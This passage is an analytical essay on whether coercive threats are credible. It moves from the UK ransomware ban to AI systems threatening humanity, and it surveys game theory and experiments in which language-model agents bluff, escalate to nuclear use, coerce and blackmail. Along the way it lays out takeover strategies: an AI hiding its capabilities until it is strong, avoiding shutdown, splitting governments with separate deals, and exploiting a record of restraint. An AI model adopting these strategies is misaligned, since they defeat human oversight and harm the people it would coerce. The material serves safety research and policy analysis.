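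Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, reports that victims the ban doesn't cover will have to tell officials about payments only after making them. An earlier version of the plan required them to report before paying, so that the government could block payments that broke sanctions. The government also won't publish a list of the infrastructure companies that the ban covers, for security reasons. A spokesperson didn't answer when asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay.

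A commitment to refuse deters only people who know about it. Attackers can recognize a hospital or a school, but they may not recognize a supplier covered by the ban, and many attack whatever they can get into. If they learn who is covered, they may move on to everyone else. Chris Atkinson of PA Consulting said in ITPro's *Ransomware payments are banned in the public sector* that he expects the ban to push attacks into other sectors, at least at first. Targets outside the ban would then be like the cities left outside Porcellacchia's bloc.

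A ban also makes the victims it covers accept losses that a fund can't fully repair. TechRepublic's *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward* reports that a patient died after the 2024 attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, because the disruption delayed a result. The £90 million the government has promised alongside the ban will help small and medium-sized businesses defend themselves and respond to attacks, not compensate hospitals. The Ransomware Task Force, a group of experts convened by the Institute for Security and Technology, opposed an American ban for similar reasons. According to IBM's *Should there be a total ban on ransomware payments?*, it thought most organizations were still too poorly prepared and small businesses might not survive a long disruption.

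The ban's supporters are betting that criminals will stop attacking British hospitals once they believe the hospitals won't pay. A government without a record of enforcing such a ban has to build that record, and some gangs may not be convinced until they have attacked a hospital and received nothing.

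## Whether an AI could be believed without a demonstration

If an artificial intelligence (AI) system made threats for its own ends, with no person behind it, its targets would have no experience of anything like it. By contrast, a hospital that has never heard of a particular ransomware gang still knows a good deal about criminals, and citizens who had never seen a Mongol knew what armies do to cities.

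In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein considers AIs that have their own goals, can reason about what others will do and are roughly as powerful as people. The paper starts from a model in which two sides divide a pot and a war would destroy part of it. If each side has an even chance of winning and a war would destroy 20 percent of the pot, fighting is worth 40 percent of the pot to each, and each prefers any split that gives it more than that. Wars happen anyway when the sides disagree about who would win, or can't trust each other to keep a bargain.

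Goldstein expects both problems to be unusually bad between people and AIs. They have never fought, so neither side could learn from earlier wars. Developers can't infer an AI's plans from how they trained it, and it may act differently in situations its training didn't cover. Each side would also have a reason to exaggerate its strength, and a bluff works better when the other side has little to check it against.

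An AI's promises would be hard to believe because AIs keep getting more powerful. Suppose people and an AI divide 100 units now and another 100 later. People would have a 90 percent chance of winning a war now, but the AI would have a 95 percent chance of winning one later. Any war destroys 20 percent of what remains to be divided, and the winner gets the rest. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 160 = 144 to people. If they keep the peace, the AI can offer them at most 100 now. Later it will accept no less than the 76 it could expect from fighting then, which leaves people at most 24. Their total from peace is at most 124, so they fight now. If the AI could give them 100 now and bind itself to leave them 50 later, they would get 150 from peace, and the AI would get 50 instead of the 16 it can expect from a war now.

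Some of the most likely disputes would be about power itself, such as whether people keep an off switch or whether an AI is allowed to improve itself. Any compromise on these questions changes who would win the next dispute. People would also have little to hold hostage. Goldstein observes that armies often spare the other side's civilians because their own could be attacked in return, while an AI may have no civilians or cities.

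### Public fear as a prior

Public fear might raise people's prior that an AI would carry out its threats enough for them to surrender without a demonstration. Goldstein cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the probability of "outcomes as bad as human extinction" at 10 percent or more. In the chain-store game, a prior of 10 percent was enough for 17 surrenders.

Fear of extinction from AI doesn't necessarily make people give in to an AI's threats, because they often fear an AI that would destroy them whatever they did. A coercer needs them to fear one that punishes refusal and spares those who comply. Suppose people lose 50 if they give in and are spared, and 100 in total if the AI harms them. If they see a 60 percent chance of punishment for refusing, they lose 60 on average by refusing. If 50 points of that chance come from an AI that keeps its bargains and 10 from one that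 would harm them anyway, they lose 55 on average by giving in, so they give in. If each kind accounts for 30 points, they lose 65 on average by giving in, so they refuse, even though the threat is equally credible.

An AI that made one demand of every government at once would, like a conqueror facing its last city, have no later targets to influence by carrying out its threat, so the threat would work only if the prior were above b.

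Many people also start out thinking that an AI is very unlikely to pose a serious threat. Goldstein expects some of those in power to assume that AIs will never be more than docile tools and to treat victory as certain. A government is likely to contain both people who dismiss the threat and people who take it seriously, and those who take it seriously may be the least willing to trust the promise.

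### What tests and incidents can prove

Ability is probably what an AI least needs a demonstration to prove. Evaluators test what AI systems can do, and developers sometimes publish reports of systems doing harm that nobody had asked for. A government can read these reports, much as the citizens can count tents, without the AI doing anything to persuade it.

Goldstein objects that nobody knows how to convert the percentage of questions an AI answers correctly into its chance of winning a conflict. Long practical tasks are better evidence than multiple-choice questions, but evaluators still choose the conditions, and opponents in a real conflict would try to stop the system.

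Ability is also only one factor in p. If a government thinks there is only a 30 percent chance that an AI would carry out a threat it was able to carry out, perfect evidence of ability can't raise p above 0.3. If b is 0.5, no test of ability could make the government yield. Similarly, exploding an atomic bomb over a desert in 1945 would have been little evidence that the United States was willing to use one in war.

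An incident in which a system causes real harm while pursuing an unrelated task does not also show that it is willing to carry out a threat. A coercer has to harm people because they refused and spare them if they comply, and the system has shown neither. If people conclude that nobody, including the system, had control over what happened, they have less reason to think that complying would protect them. Developers may also retrain or withdraw the system afterward, so the incident may be little evidence of how the system that makes the next threat would behave.

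### Copies and successors

Developers can run many identical copies of one AI, so people could reasonably take one copy's conduct as a guide to how another would act in similar circumstances. This gives a new AI an advantage that no army has. Citizens learned little from the sack of another town if they doubted that the army had the same attitude to theirs.

But developers also modify and retire AIs, as *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) points out. The paper includes a model in which some variants of an AI care about people and leave them resources, while misaligned variants keep everything for their own goals. Giving up resources puts the caring variants at a disadvantage, so they survive only if monitors catch enough of the misaligned ones. If the monitors come from the AI population, they become less reliable as misaligned variants spread. Monitors that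 would catch 80 percent of misaligned variants in a healthy population would catch 40 percent once half the population was misaligned. Misaligned variants die out if their share of the population starts below a tipping point and take over if it starts above. A promise from today's copies would therefore be weak evidence of how the AIs of a few years later would behave.

Earlier models' good conduct is weak evidence of how a more powerful AI would behave. A weak AI under supervision has strong reason to behave well whatever its goals, just as a growing army has reason to be kind to the first few cities it captures. Developers also keep the systems that behave well under supervision.

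A good record could also make a threat harder to believe. If thousands of copies of an AI have worked for years without threatening anyone, a government that receives a threat in the AI's name may suspect a malfunction, or a person pretending to be the AI. Sicilian shopkeepers similarly doubted whether the men demanding money were really from the Mafia, and a threat sent as a message is easier to fake than one made in person.

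### Commitments that others can read

An army can't show citizens what its general is thinking, but a computer program might allow something close to this, since anyone who can read the program can work out what it will do if they refuse its demands.

Game theorists study this possibility with program games, which *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces to work by Ariel Rubinstein in 1998 and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004. Each player submits a program, which reads the other program's code and then chooses a move. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players might get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. A player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players do this, both get 3. If only one does,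 the other gets at most 1. The players can therefore trust each other even if they meet only once and have no track record.

This program fails if the two copies differ by a single character. Later designs don't need identical code. Some cooperate whenever they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them. Others cooperate outright with a small probability, say 5 percent, and otherwise simulate the other program's response to them and copy it. When two of these simulating programs meet, they simulate each other in a chain that has a 5 percent chance of stopping at each step, so it lasts about 20 steps on average. The chain always ends in cooperation, which every program in it copies. The 2022 note proves that the simulating and proof-based designs also cooperate with each other.

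With three players, each program has two others to simulate. If a program has a 5 percent chance of stopping without simulating them, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the number keeps growing. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes the result as a hydra. Several governments that wanted to check one another and an AI this way would need a different method.

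A coercer could use a readable program to threaten as well as to cooperate. If a government can see that the program will punish refusal and that nobody can change it, the coercer needs no demonstration, because the chance of punishment is the chance that the program can carry it out. But the government could submit its own program that refuses every threat, and if the coercer reads it first, threatening has no purpose. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) summarizes earlier work in which letting players simulate each other brings about cooperation if distrust is the only obstacle, but can leave players worse off by making new threats possible.

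AIs would be easier to read than people. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other, who doesn't know whether this has happened. People may be able to run a copy of an AI and watch what it does when someone refuses a demand, while an AI can't run a copy of a government's cabinet. This test would expose a bluff, but it would also expose an AI that meant its threat, perhaps before it was in a position to make one.

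The main objection is that a person cannot read today's AI systems as they could a short program, because the systems' behavior comes from an enormous set of numbers that developers adjust during training. Goldstein counts this opacity among the reasons to expect mistakes about them. The target must also know that the program it has read is the one that will act.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine this problem in a different setting, where the United States wants to assure rival governments that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. The rivals would have to verify that the AI systems they know about lack the ability or inclination to help with such an attack, and that no other powerful systems exist, which might mean tracking a large share of the country's computing hardware. Anyone who has a model's weights can also cheaply undo the training that makes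 it refuse requests.

Inspection would add more credibility to an AI's threats than to its promises. A government can believe a threat if it knows of one system that will carry it out, but to believe a promise it needs to know that no system will break it, which is much harder to prove.

### Letting a machine decide

A human government can try to make its threats more credible by handing the decision to a machine. A leader who sets up an automatic nuclear response is like Schelling's driver in a game of chicken, who throws the steering wheel out of the window. The Soviet Union partly automated its response with a system called Dead Hand. If the system detected signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker.

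In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether such threats work. British respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, and in the other an AI system launches automatically when it detects a NATO strike. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO carried out a strike, and said whether they would support one.

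| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make the threat more believable? | yes, by 12 points | yes | no, about 39% either way |
| Did it make people less willing to cross the line? | yes | not significantly | yes, by about 9 points |
| Did it make an accidental launch seem more likely? | yes, by 13 points | yes | no |

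The members of Parliament thought the two threats equally likely to lead to a nuclear attack, but they were less willing to risk it when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the legislators may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated system, or thought it would be easier to justify backing down from a machine. Either explanation would mean that p alone doesn't determine whether people yield. The effect of automation was limited, however, as 42 to 47 percent of respondents in the first study supported crossing the line.

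Automated nuclear threats may work against the coercer in the longer term. An earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), reports that they made the public more supportive of military spending than vague threats that did not mention nuclear weapons. The published version finds no significant difference in this effect between automated and non-automated nuclear threats, so an explicit nuclear threat may be enough to cause it.

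The experiment offers less support than it seems to for the idea that an unknown coercer could be believed. Respondents read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that Russia had switched the system on. Nobody would vouch for a newcomer in this way. The machine in the story is also frightening because it follows a fixed rule and can't reconsider. An AI that could negotiate over its demands could presumably reconsider too.

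Such an AI could still have a simpler program carry out its threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how conflicts between AIs might start, suggests in its April 2026 research agenda that AIs might make credible commitments by deploying subagents, which are separate programs bound to instructions that others can audit. The target would need to be sure that the AI had not kept a way to override the subagent. The target could also doubt, as Adolph and Wolfstetter's cities do, that the AI had ever wanted to bind itself.

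### Why a demonstration could defeat its purpose

An AI that lacked these substitutes could fall back on a demonstration, as conquerors did. But a demonstration could reveal the AI to the people it wants to threaten, who may own the computers it runs on and be able to shut it down. An army outside a city is already visible, and the citizens can't shut it down.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* argues that people will halt an AI when its later independence and bargaining power would be greatest. Halting is a loss to both sides that a credible promise would avoid, as in the example with 100 units now and 100 later. If people would halt a highly capable AI once they knew how capable it was, demonstrating its ability would lead them to halt it.

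In an invented example, an AI values getting its demand at 100, carrying on unnoticed at 40 and being shut down at 0. If it makes a threat without a demonstration, it succeeds 20 percent of the time. Otherwise people investigate, and half the time they shut it down. The threat is worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 36. If the AI first demonstrates what it can do, people give in 30 percent of the time and shut it down 70 percent of the time, so the threat is worth 30. The demonstration makes surrender more likely, but the AI would do best to make no threat, which is worth 40.

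People would also have a reason to unite. Targets that distrust a coercer's promises need fewer partners to make refusal worthwhile, and they may have little trust in an AI with no record and growing power. After an attack on one country, every other country would know what it might face later.

The argument is weaker if people can't shut the AI down, or can't agree to do it. Some governments might also mistake a demonstration for an accident or a rival's operation. They would then be slower to unite, but also slower to give in to the AI, because they wouldn't know it was responsible.

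### Bargaining with divided governments

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 podcast interview, Patel asks the researcher Carl Shulman whether people could coordinate against a hostile AI. Shulman doubts it. He argues that governments treat a power able to kill most of their people differently from a criminal, because they negotiate with a state that can destroy them. Patel objects that leaders would see that the AI really aimed to take over, and might accept terrible losses to prevent it. Shulman replies that they would be choosing between near-certain death now and a promise that might be true, with no good way to check the promise.

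The earlier formula gives this some support. If leaders think the AI has an even chance of keeping its word, and giving in would be half as bad as punishment, b is 0.75. Leaders who are 90 percent sure of punishment would therefore give in to a coercer they only half trust. But b is close to 1 if they also think losing control to an AI would be nearly as bad as destruction.

Shulman expects offers as well as threats. Governments that were behind in AI might give a great deal for the most advanced systems, and each might worry that another would accept if it refused. The AI could partly make up for the lack of trust by offering benefits that a government could check immediately. Separate deals like these broke up the coalition of ten cities, and rival governments may distrust each other more than neighboring cities do.

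His scenario leaves out some of the difficulty because it begins after people have lost control of the computers the AI runs on and after the AI has shown what it can do. It therefore addresses whether people would unite after a demonstration more than whether they would believe an AI without one.

A threat of mass harm also has a weakness that the threat to sack one city lacks. If the harm would fall on everyone, a government that gives in is safe only if the others give in too. Suppose ten governments receive the same demand, and each thinks that each of the other nine is 90 percent likely to comply, independently of the rest. The chance that all nine comply is 39 percent. Suppose also that a government loses 50 by complying, that its total loss is 100 if the threat is carried out, whether or not it complied, and that the AI is 70 percent likely to carry out the threat if anyone refuses.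 A government then loses 70 on average by refusing and about 71 by complying. If the threat were aimed only at those who refuse, a government that complied would lose 50.

Shulman sees an AI as more dangerous than a state in that the prospect of mutual destruction would deter it less. Developers constantly create and destroy copies of an AI during training, so he thinks the goals that survive are unlikely to include the survival of any one copy. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) likewise warns that sanctions, legal liability and even force may have little effect on an uncontrolled AI that can copy itself and secure its own computing power. Threats from an AI that is hard to deter are also easier to believe, because it has less to lose by carrying them out. But Shulman notes that such an AI would need some way to rebuild the industry it depends on, which he calls an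 extreme technological demand. Until it had one, destroying its targets would mean destroying its own support.

### Cortés and other strangers

Shulman mentions the Spanish conquest of Mexico as an example of a small force that won by attracting local allies. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) develops the comparison. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men. By the final assault on the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, many from cities that resented Aztec rule. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers during a civil war. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque took strategic ports around the Indian Ocean with about a thousand men, against opponents who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

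Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large territories with better diplomacy and somewhat better technology, and that an AI might do the same. He says he is not a historian and that one set of cases proves nothing about AI.

Being unknown helped the conquistadors get their promises believed, even if it did nothing for their threats, because local rulers could not have known of any earlier treachery. Pizarro got close to the Inca emperor by saying that he came in peace, then took him hostage. The Spanish signed treaties with their Mexican allies and later broke them. An AI might benefit in the same way the first time, but governments now know this history and might be more wary.

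The conquerors were also people, with motives that local rulers could at least partly understand. Kokotajlo notes that the conquerors' claim to represent a large state may have helped persuade rulers to listen to them. Cortés's allies shared an enemy with him and could watch his soldiers fight beside theirs. An AI and a discontented government might not have a common enemy, although a rival country ahead in AI development could be one.

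### Strong enough to take, or quiet enough to wait

An AI that can get what it wants by force doesn't need its threats to be believed. Goldstein limits his analysis to a broad middle range of power for this reason. People don't bargain with ants, and an AI vastly stronger than humanity would have as little need to make credible threats.

An AI that can hide also has less need to make threats. Shulman argues that if developers think they control an AI and keep giving it more computers and responsibilities, it may gain more by waiting than by making demands. When it acts, people may find that the machines they built no longer obey them, and the AI would never have needed to convince anyone of a threat. Coercion is most useful to an AI that has been discovered, or expects to be, before it is strong enough to take what it wants. Shulman also mentions that an AI might act early because it expects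 a later system to replace it.

A threat can therefore be a sign of limited strength. Before hearing from an AI, a government might see a 20 percent chance that it could take what it wants by force, a 30 percent chance that it could only punish refusal, and a 50 percent chance that it could do neither. If an AI of the first kind would always act without making a threat, then a threat rules out that kind, and the chance that the AI can punish refusal falls from 50 percent to 37.5 percent. The inference is less secure if a strong AI would prefer to avoid a fight, just as an army that could storm a city usually prefers that it surrender.

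### Committing first

People could try to make threats pointless by committing never to give in, since giving in invites more threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* adds that carrying out a threat probably does the threatener's image more harm than good in most cases.

A coercer can also commit, and then it matters who commits first. *The Commitment Races problem* describes agents that choose only by the consequences of their actions. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to yield, and will yield to anyone who has already made a credible commitment. Each therefore gains by committing before the others, and so before it has thought carefully. In one of the essay's examples, two AIs both commit to punishing bullies but use different formulas for a fair division. When they meet, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they fight a war that neither wanted.

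The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a simpler example, in which two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of some resource, and each learns of the other's commitment only after making its own. To avoid a conflict, each could promise to withdraw its demand if the two are incompatible. But an opponent who knew about that promise could exploit it by demanding more, so each has a reason not to make it.

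The essay considers the objection that people seldom end up in such fights. It replies that software makes drastic commitments easier than human willpower does, and that AIs may care less about their reputations if they don't expect to live among others of similar strength. Its author says the claims are strong but weakly held. A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), proposed that each side avoid simulating the other until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, although the proposal might still stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster.

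A commitment to refuse an AI's demands has to reach the AI before it commits to its threat. A law requiring refusal helps because it is public and slow to repeal. But a government can suspend it in an emergency, and an AI would know this.

### Deflecting the harm

A different approach is to accept that threats will happen and try to make them less harmful when they fail. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), a person called Bob hands some decisions to an AI agent, which someone else may threaten. Bob gives the agent a surrogate goal, which he doesn't care about, and the agent responds to threats against it exactly as it would to threats against what Bob values. If carrying out a threat against the surrogate goal takes fewer resources, the threatener has a reason to target that goal instead.

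Suppose the agent gives in to threats 60 percent of the time. Bob loses 50 when it gives in and 100 when it refuses, because the threatener then always carries out its threat. His average loss is 70. If the threatener targets the surrogate goal instead, Bob still loses 50 when the agent gives in but nothing when it refuses, so his average loss falls to 30. The threatener still gets what it wants 60 percent of the time.

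The Center on Long-Term Risk calls changes like this safe Pareto improvements, because they leave every party better off whatever its original strategy was. It worries that safer conflict will tempt the parties to demand more, and that an AI that has already made other commitments may be unable to adopt a surrogate goal. The idea is much easier to apply to an AI agent than to citizens, because developers can train the agent to care about a token, while citizens can't decide to mind losing a straw city as much as losing their own.

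### Restraint that others can check

The promise is harder to make credible than the threat, and Patell and Guest's work on American restraint is the most detailed account of why. In the power shift problem, a penalty for breaking the promise that seems large today may be trivial to a country that powerful AI has made much richer. In the type shift problem, a government that sincerely means to be restrained may change its mind, or lose office, by the time it is dominant. Both problems apply at least as well to an AI, because it may gain power faster than a country and its developers may retrain it.

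Sunk costs can make a threat credible because a coercer that means it will spend more than a bluffer. With a promise of restraint, the state that doesn't mean it will spend more. Suppose a state would lose 40 in a preventive war. A restrained state will spend up to 40 to reassure its rivals and avoid the war. An aggressive state that also hopes to gain 100 by crushing them later will spend up to 140. It would match any sum a restrained state would spend, so the rivals learn nothing from the spending.

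A deposit might do better. The state could hand assets worth 150 to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise, so that the aggressive state would no longer gain by attacking. But if powerful AI raised the possible gain to 1,000, the deposit would have little effect. The state could also wait to attack until it got the deposit back. One answer, from Patell and Guest, is for the state to house a large number of AI chips in another country indefinitely and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them.

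The strongest guarantees would make the promise impossible to break, for example with weapons that can only fire in response to an attack, or AI systems that reliably refuse to help with an attack. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so each system would also have to refuse to help build a successor that lacks the same guarantee. Patell and Guest warn that a method for making an AI's behavior permanent could make bad behavior permanent too, and would make mistakes harder to correct.

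They think restraint is easier to achieve if rivals are uncertain, since it then only has to make rivals doubt the danger enough not to attack. The city's formula doesn't require certainty either. With s = 50 and a 90 percent chance of punishment, the citizens will surrender even if they think the army is only 20 percent likely to keep its word.

Checkable promises can help a coercer. An AI's threats would work better if people could verify that it would spare those who complied, though they would have nothing to fear from those threats if they could verify that it would harm nobody.

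An AI would also have reasons to doubt people's promises. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers offering rewards to misaligned AIs that are too weak to take over but could help people against more dangerous ones later. Such an AI can't be sure of getting the reward, so people would have to offer more to make up for the risk. If the AI would lose 10 by helping and sees a 50% chance of getting the reward, it has to value the reward at more than 20. People have hardly any record of keeping promises to AIs. They could start one while the promises are still easy to keep. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* adds that a commitment device is most likely to work if both sides agree on it while people still have leverage, which is another reason to start early.

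## How language-model agents make and answer threats

Goldstein and Shulman reason about AIs that don't exist yet, but researchers can already watch language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, threaten one another. An experimenter can use a written prompt to give a model a role, such as a head of state or an assistant booking a meeting, and can make it the coercer or the target.

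### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear-armed states through 21 crises. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. One state had the better nuclear arsenal and the other the larger army.

Each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and privately chose what they would actually do. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither player saw the other's announcement or action until the turn ended, so a threat could affect only later turns. On those turns, each player could compare its rival's last five announcements with what the rival had done. The player that acted more forcefully gained territory, and a player with a large enough lead won the game.

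The games lasted 329 turns. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to using them. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of these, and after only 18 percent of those at or above the level of a tactical nuclear strike. (A separate count in the appendix gives 4 out of 28, or 14 percent.) Opponents de-escalated at about the same rate after explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that" (77 of 285, or 27 percent).

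These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents stepped down after turns with no nuclear action. If that was also 25 percent of the time, the nuclear actions achieved nothing. If it was 10 percent, they helped, although they usually failed.

According to Payne, the few threats that worked came from players that had already shown they would follow through. People in the laboratory chain-store games also mostly waited to see a fight before they backed down. But Payne's rules favored acting over threatening. Until one side had used a nuclear weapon, they counted a threat to destroy the other side's cities as a much milder one, which gained less territory.

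### A misleading record of restraint

GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 explicit threats and often did less than it had threatened. In the nine games without a deadline, its opponents learned they could safely ignore its threats. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the other twelve games, where the story set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
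| Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 17% | 100% |
| Opponents' ratings that called its resolve highly credible | 43% | 67% |

Claude was close to winning on turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff. GPT-5.2 had not carried out a nuclear threat, and Claude read this as a sign that GPT-5.2 was losing its resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities, and the scoring gave GPT-5.2 enough territory to win outright.

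Gemini made a similar mistake in a 20-turn game. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional attack. Gemini noted this mismatch and predicted another conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, and one of the simulation's random accidents turned them into all-out nuclear war. In another game, Gemini recognized that GPT-5.2's false alarms might hide a real strike but still predicted that no strike would come.

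GPT-5.2's opponents treated its restraint as evidence of what it would do in a situation that had not yet arisen. Suppose Gemini thought there was a 40 percent chance that GPT-5.2 would use nuclear weapons rather than lose. If both a player that would do so and one that would not would hold back while they still had time to recover, then 18 turns of restraint are equally likely from either. By the odds rule, Gemini's estimate should stay at 40 percent.

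Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but in the middle of the scale, which includes nuclear tests and limited strikes, it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time. Its opponents could see this pattern in their records but didn't adapt to it. A coercer that keeps its word over small things may be building trust that it will exploit later.

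Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from its training, in which human raters reward answers they consider harmless, and that the prospect of certain defeat could override that restraint. Nobody outside OpenAI, its developer, can check this. The deadlines also came with different stories, some warning of a first strike or the destruction of the player's government, so the games can't show how much of the change the deadlines themselves caused.

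### Why nobody gave way

No model chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 options, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputations.

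The rules may be a simpler explanation. Territory depended on the gap between the players' actions, so a player that conceded while its rival pressed on would have lost more of it, and no rule protected a player that gave way. Yielding was therefore about as bad as defeat. In terms of the city example, b was close to 1, and even a fully credible threat gave little reason to yield. Several scenarios also told the players that backing down would lose them their allies or invite challenges elsewhere.

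When yielding isn't safe, a credible threat can give its target a reason to attack first. Two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible, used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and finished their game by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible, but each believed the other would show restraint. They played all 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon.

### Newer models and other questions

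Developers have since replaced all three of Payne's models with newer ones. No one seems to have published a replication of the simulation with the newer models, but other researchers have run related tests.

Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, had eight mostly newer models play 3,604 games about American pressure to take control of Greenland. The models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. The United States gained Greenland peacefully in only 1.9 percent of the games analyzed for this outcome, and only three of the models ever achieved it. Prompts that stressed Greenland's right to self-determination reduced escalation almost to its starting level. Adl and Williams ran out of money before completing the full design.

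These results fit Payne's finding that models resist pressure, but suggest that a few sentences in the prompt can change how much they resist. Payne ran every game in English, and some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English, according to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026).

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested how stable such choices are by asking eight models multiple-choice questions about what a government should do, with no opponent to respond. Each of its 76 escalation scenarios offered five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, depending on the model. Seven of the eight chose these options most often when advising North Korea.

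Jensen and colleagues put every question to every model five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. If a model often changes its answer to the same question, six games between two models are too few to tell a consistent tendency from chance. Payne acknowledges that 21 games can't support firm statistical conclusions.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a wargame between two nuclear-armed states led by AI players. They say nobody can yet tell where AI escalation comes from.

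### From models to governments

A government that refuses a nuclear threat risks its people, but a model has nothing at stake in a simulated war. Payne found that at least one player reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games, although no government has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. He suggests that models may lack the fear that restrains people. If so, the 25 percent rate probably understates how often frightened leaders would back down. It is also possible that governments have held back only because no crisis has yet pushed them hard enough.

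The models' assigned roles influenced their behavior. Payne's prompt described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and willing to take risks, so when Gemini wrote that its unpredictability was a tool, it was partly repeating its instructions. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and that the differences between models persisted in both roles. This makes it less likely that the roles explain those differences, but the roles could still have made all three models more aggressive.

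Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no wargame run with language models should inform policy without a safety case, a documented, auditable argument that its use is safe. One of his concerns is that a model may both choose the players' moves and decide the outcomes. Payne avoided this by using fixed rules to determine outcomes. Matlin thinks the proper use of open-ended wargames today is to find faults in AI agents that might influence decisions.

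These games are therefore weak evidence about threats against people, but better evidence about threats between AI agents, where the targets will also be models.

### Threats over a meeting

In Anthropic's 2025 "Agentic Misalignment" tests, models acting as agents in fictional settings sometimes resorted to blackmail without being told to. The tests showed that a model might make a threat, but not whether the target would give in.

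Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested whether threats between agents work. In one setting, two AI assistants negotiate a meeting time for their users. One assistant is told either to negotiate fairly or to get its preferred time by persuasion, deception or coercion. In the coercion runs, it also has tools that can penalize the other assistant. That assistant scores 1 for its preferred time, 0.5 for another acceptable time, and 0 for a bad time or no meeting.

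When the assistant negotiated fairly, it got its preferred time in 2.7 percent of runs. The table shows the results for the other instructions. The last column gives the highest average score that the first two columns allow.

| Instruction | Got preferred time | No deal | Average score, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% | 0.78 |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% | 0.54 |

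Assistants that used coercion got their preferred time about 20 times as often as those that negotiated fairly, but breakdowns canceled out most of the gain. If an assistant can get a compromise worth 0.5, holding out for its preferred time is better only if the other side gives in more than half the time. Here the other side gave in only slightly more often than that. A breakdown was also worse for both users than a compromise.

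The result depended on which models were negotiating. Coercion helped in nine of 18 pairings and hurt in seven. Most breakdowns occurred when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the target. It tended to offer a compromise instead of conceding, and the coercer often held out for more. A coercer that knew of this tendency would have done better to accept the compromise.

The 44.7 percent figure is probably too high. Smith and colleagues allowed 8 turns in the coercion runs but 12 in the others, so some talks may have ended before the assistants could agree. The assistants' users were also imaginary, and a missed meeting is a small loss.

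The experiment also covered models newer than those in Anthropic's 2025 tests. Across all the study's settings, Claude Opus 4.6 made a threat in 17 of 2,221 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 2,240, although both had instructions to coerce. All 21 threats came in the scheduling talks, and in each the model threatened to give the other assistant a bad review or report it. Some other developers' models made threats far more often.

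This doesn't settle whether the newer Claude models would blackmail anyone, because a model that refuses an instruction to coerce may still make a threat when it would serve the model's own goal. Models may also behave better or worse when they recognize a test, and Smith and colleagues did not control for this.

### Something harmless to threaten

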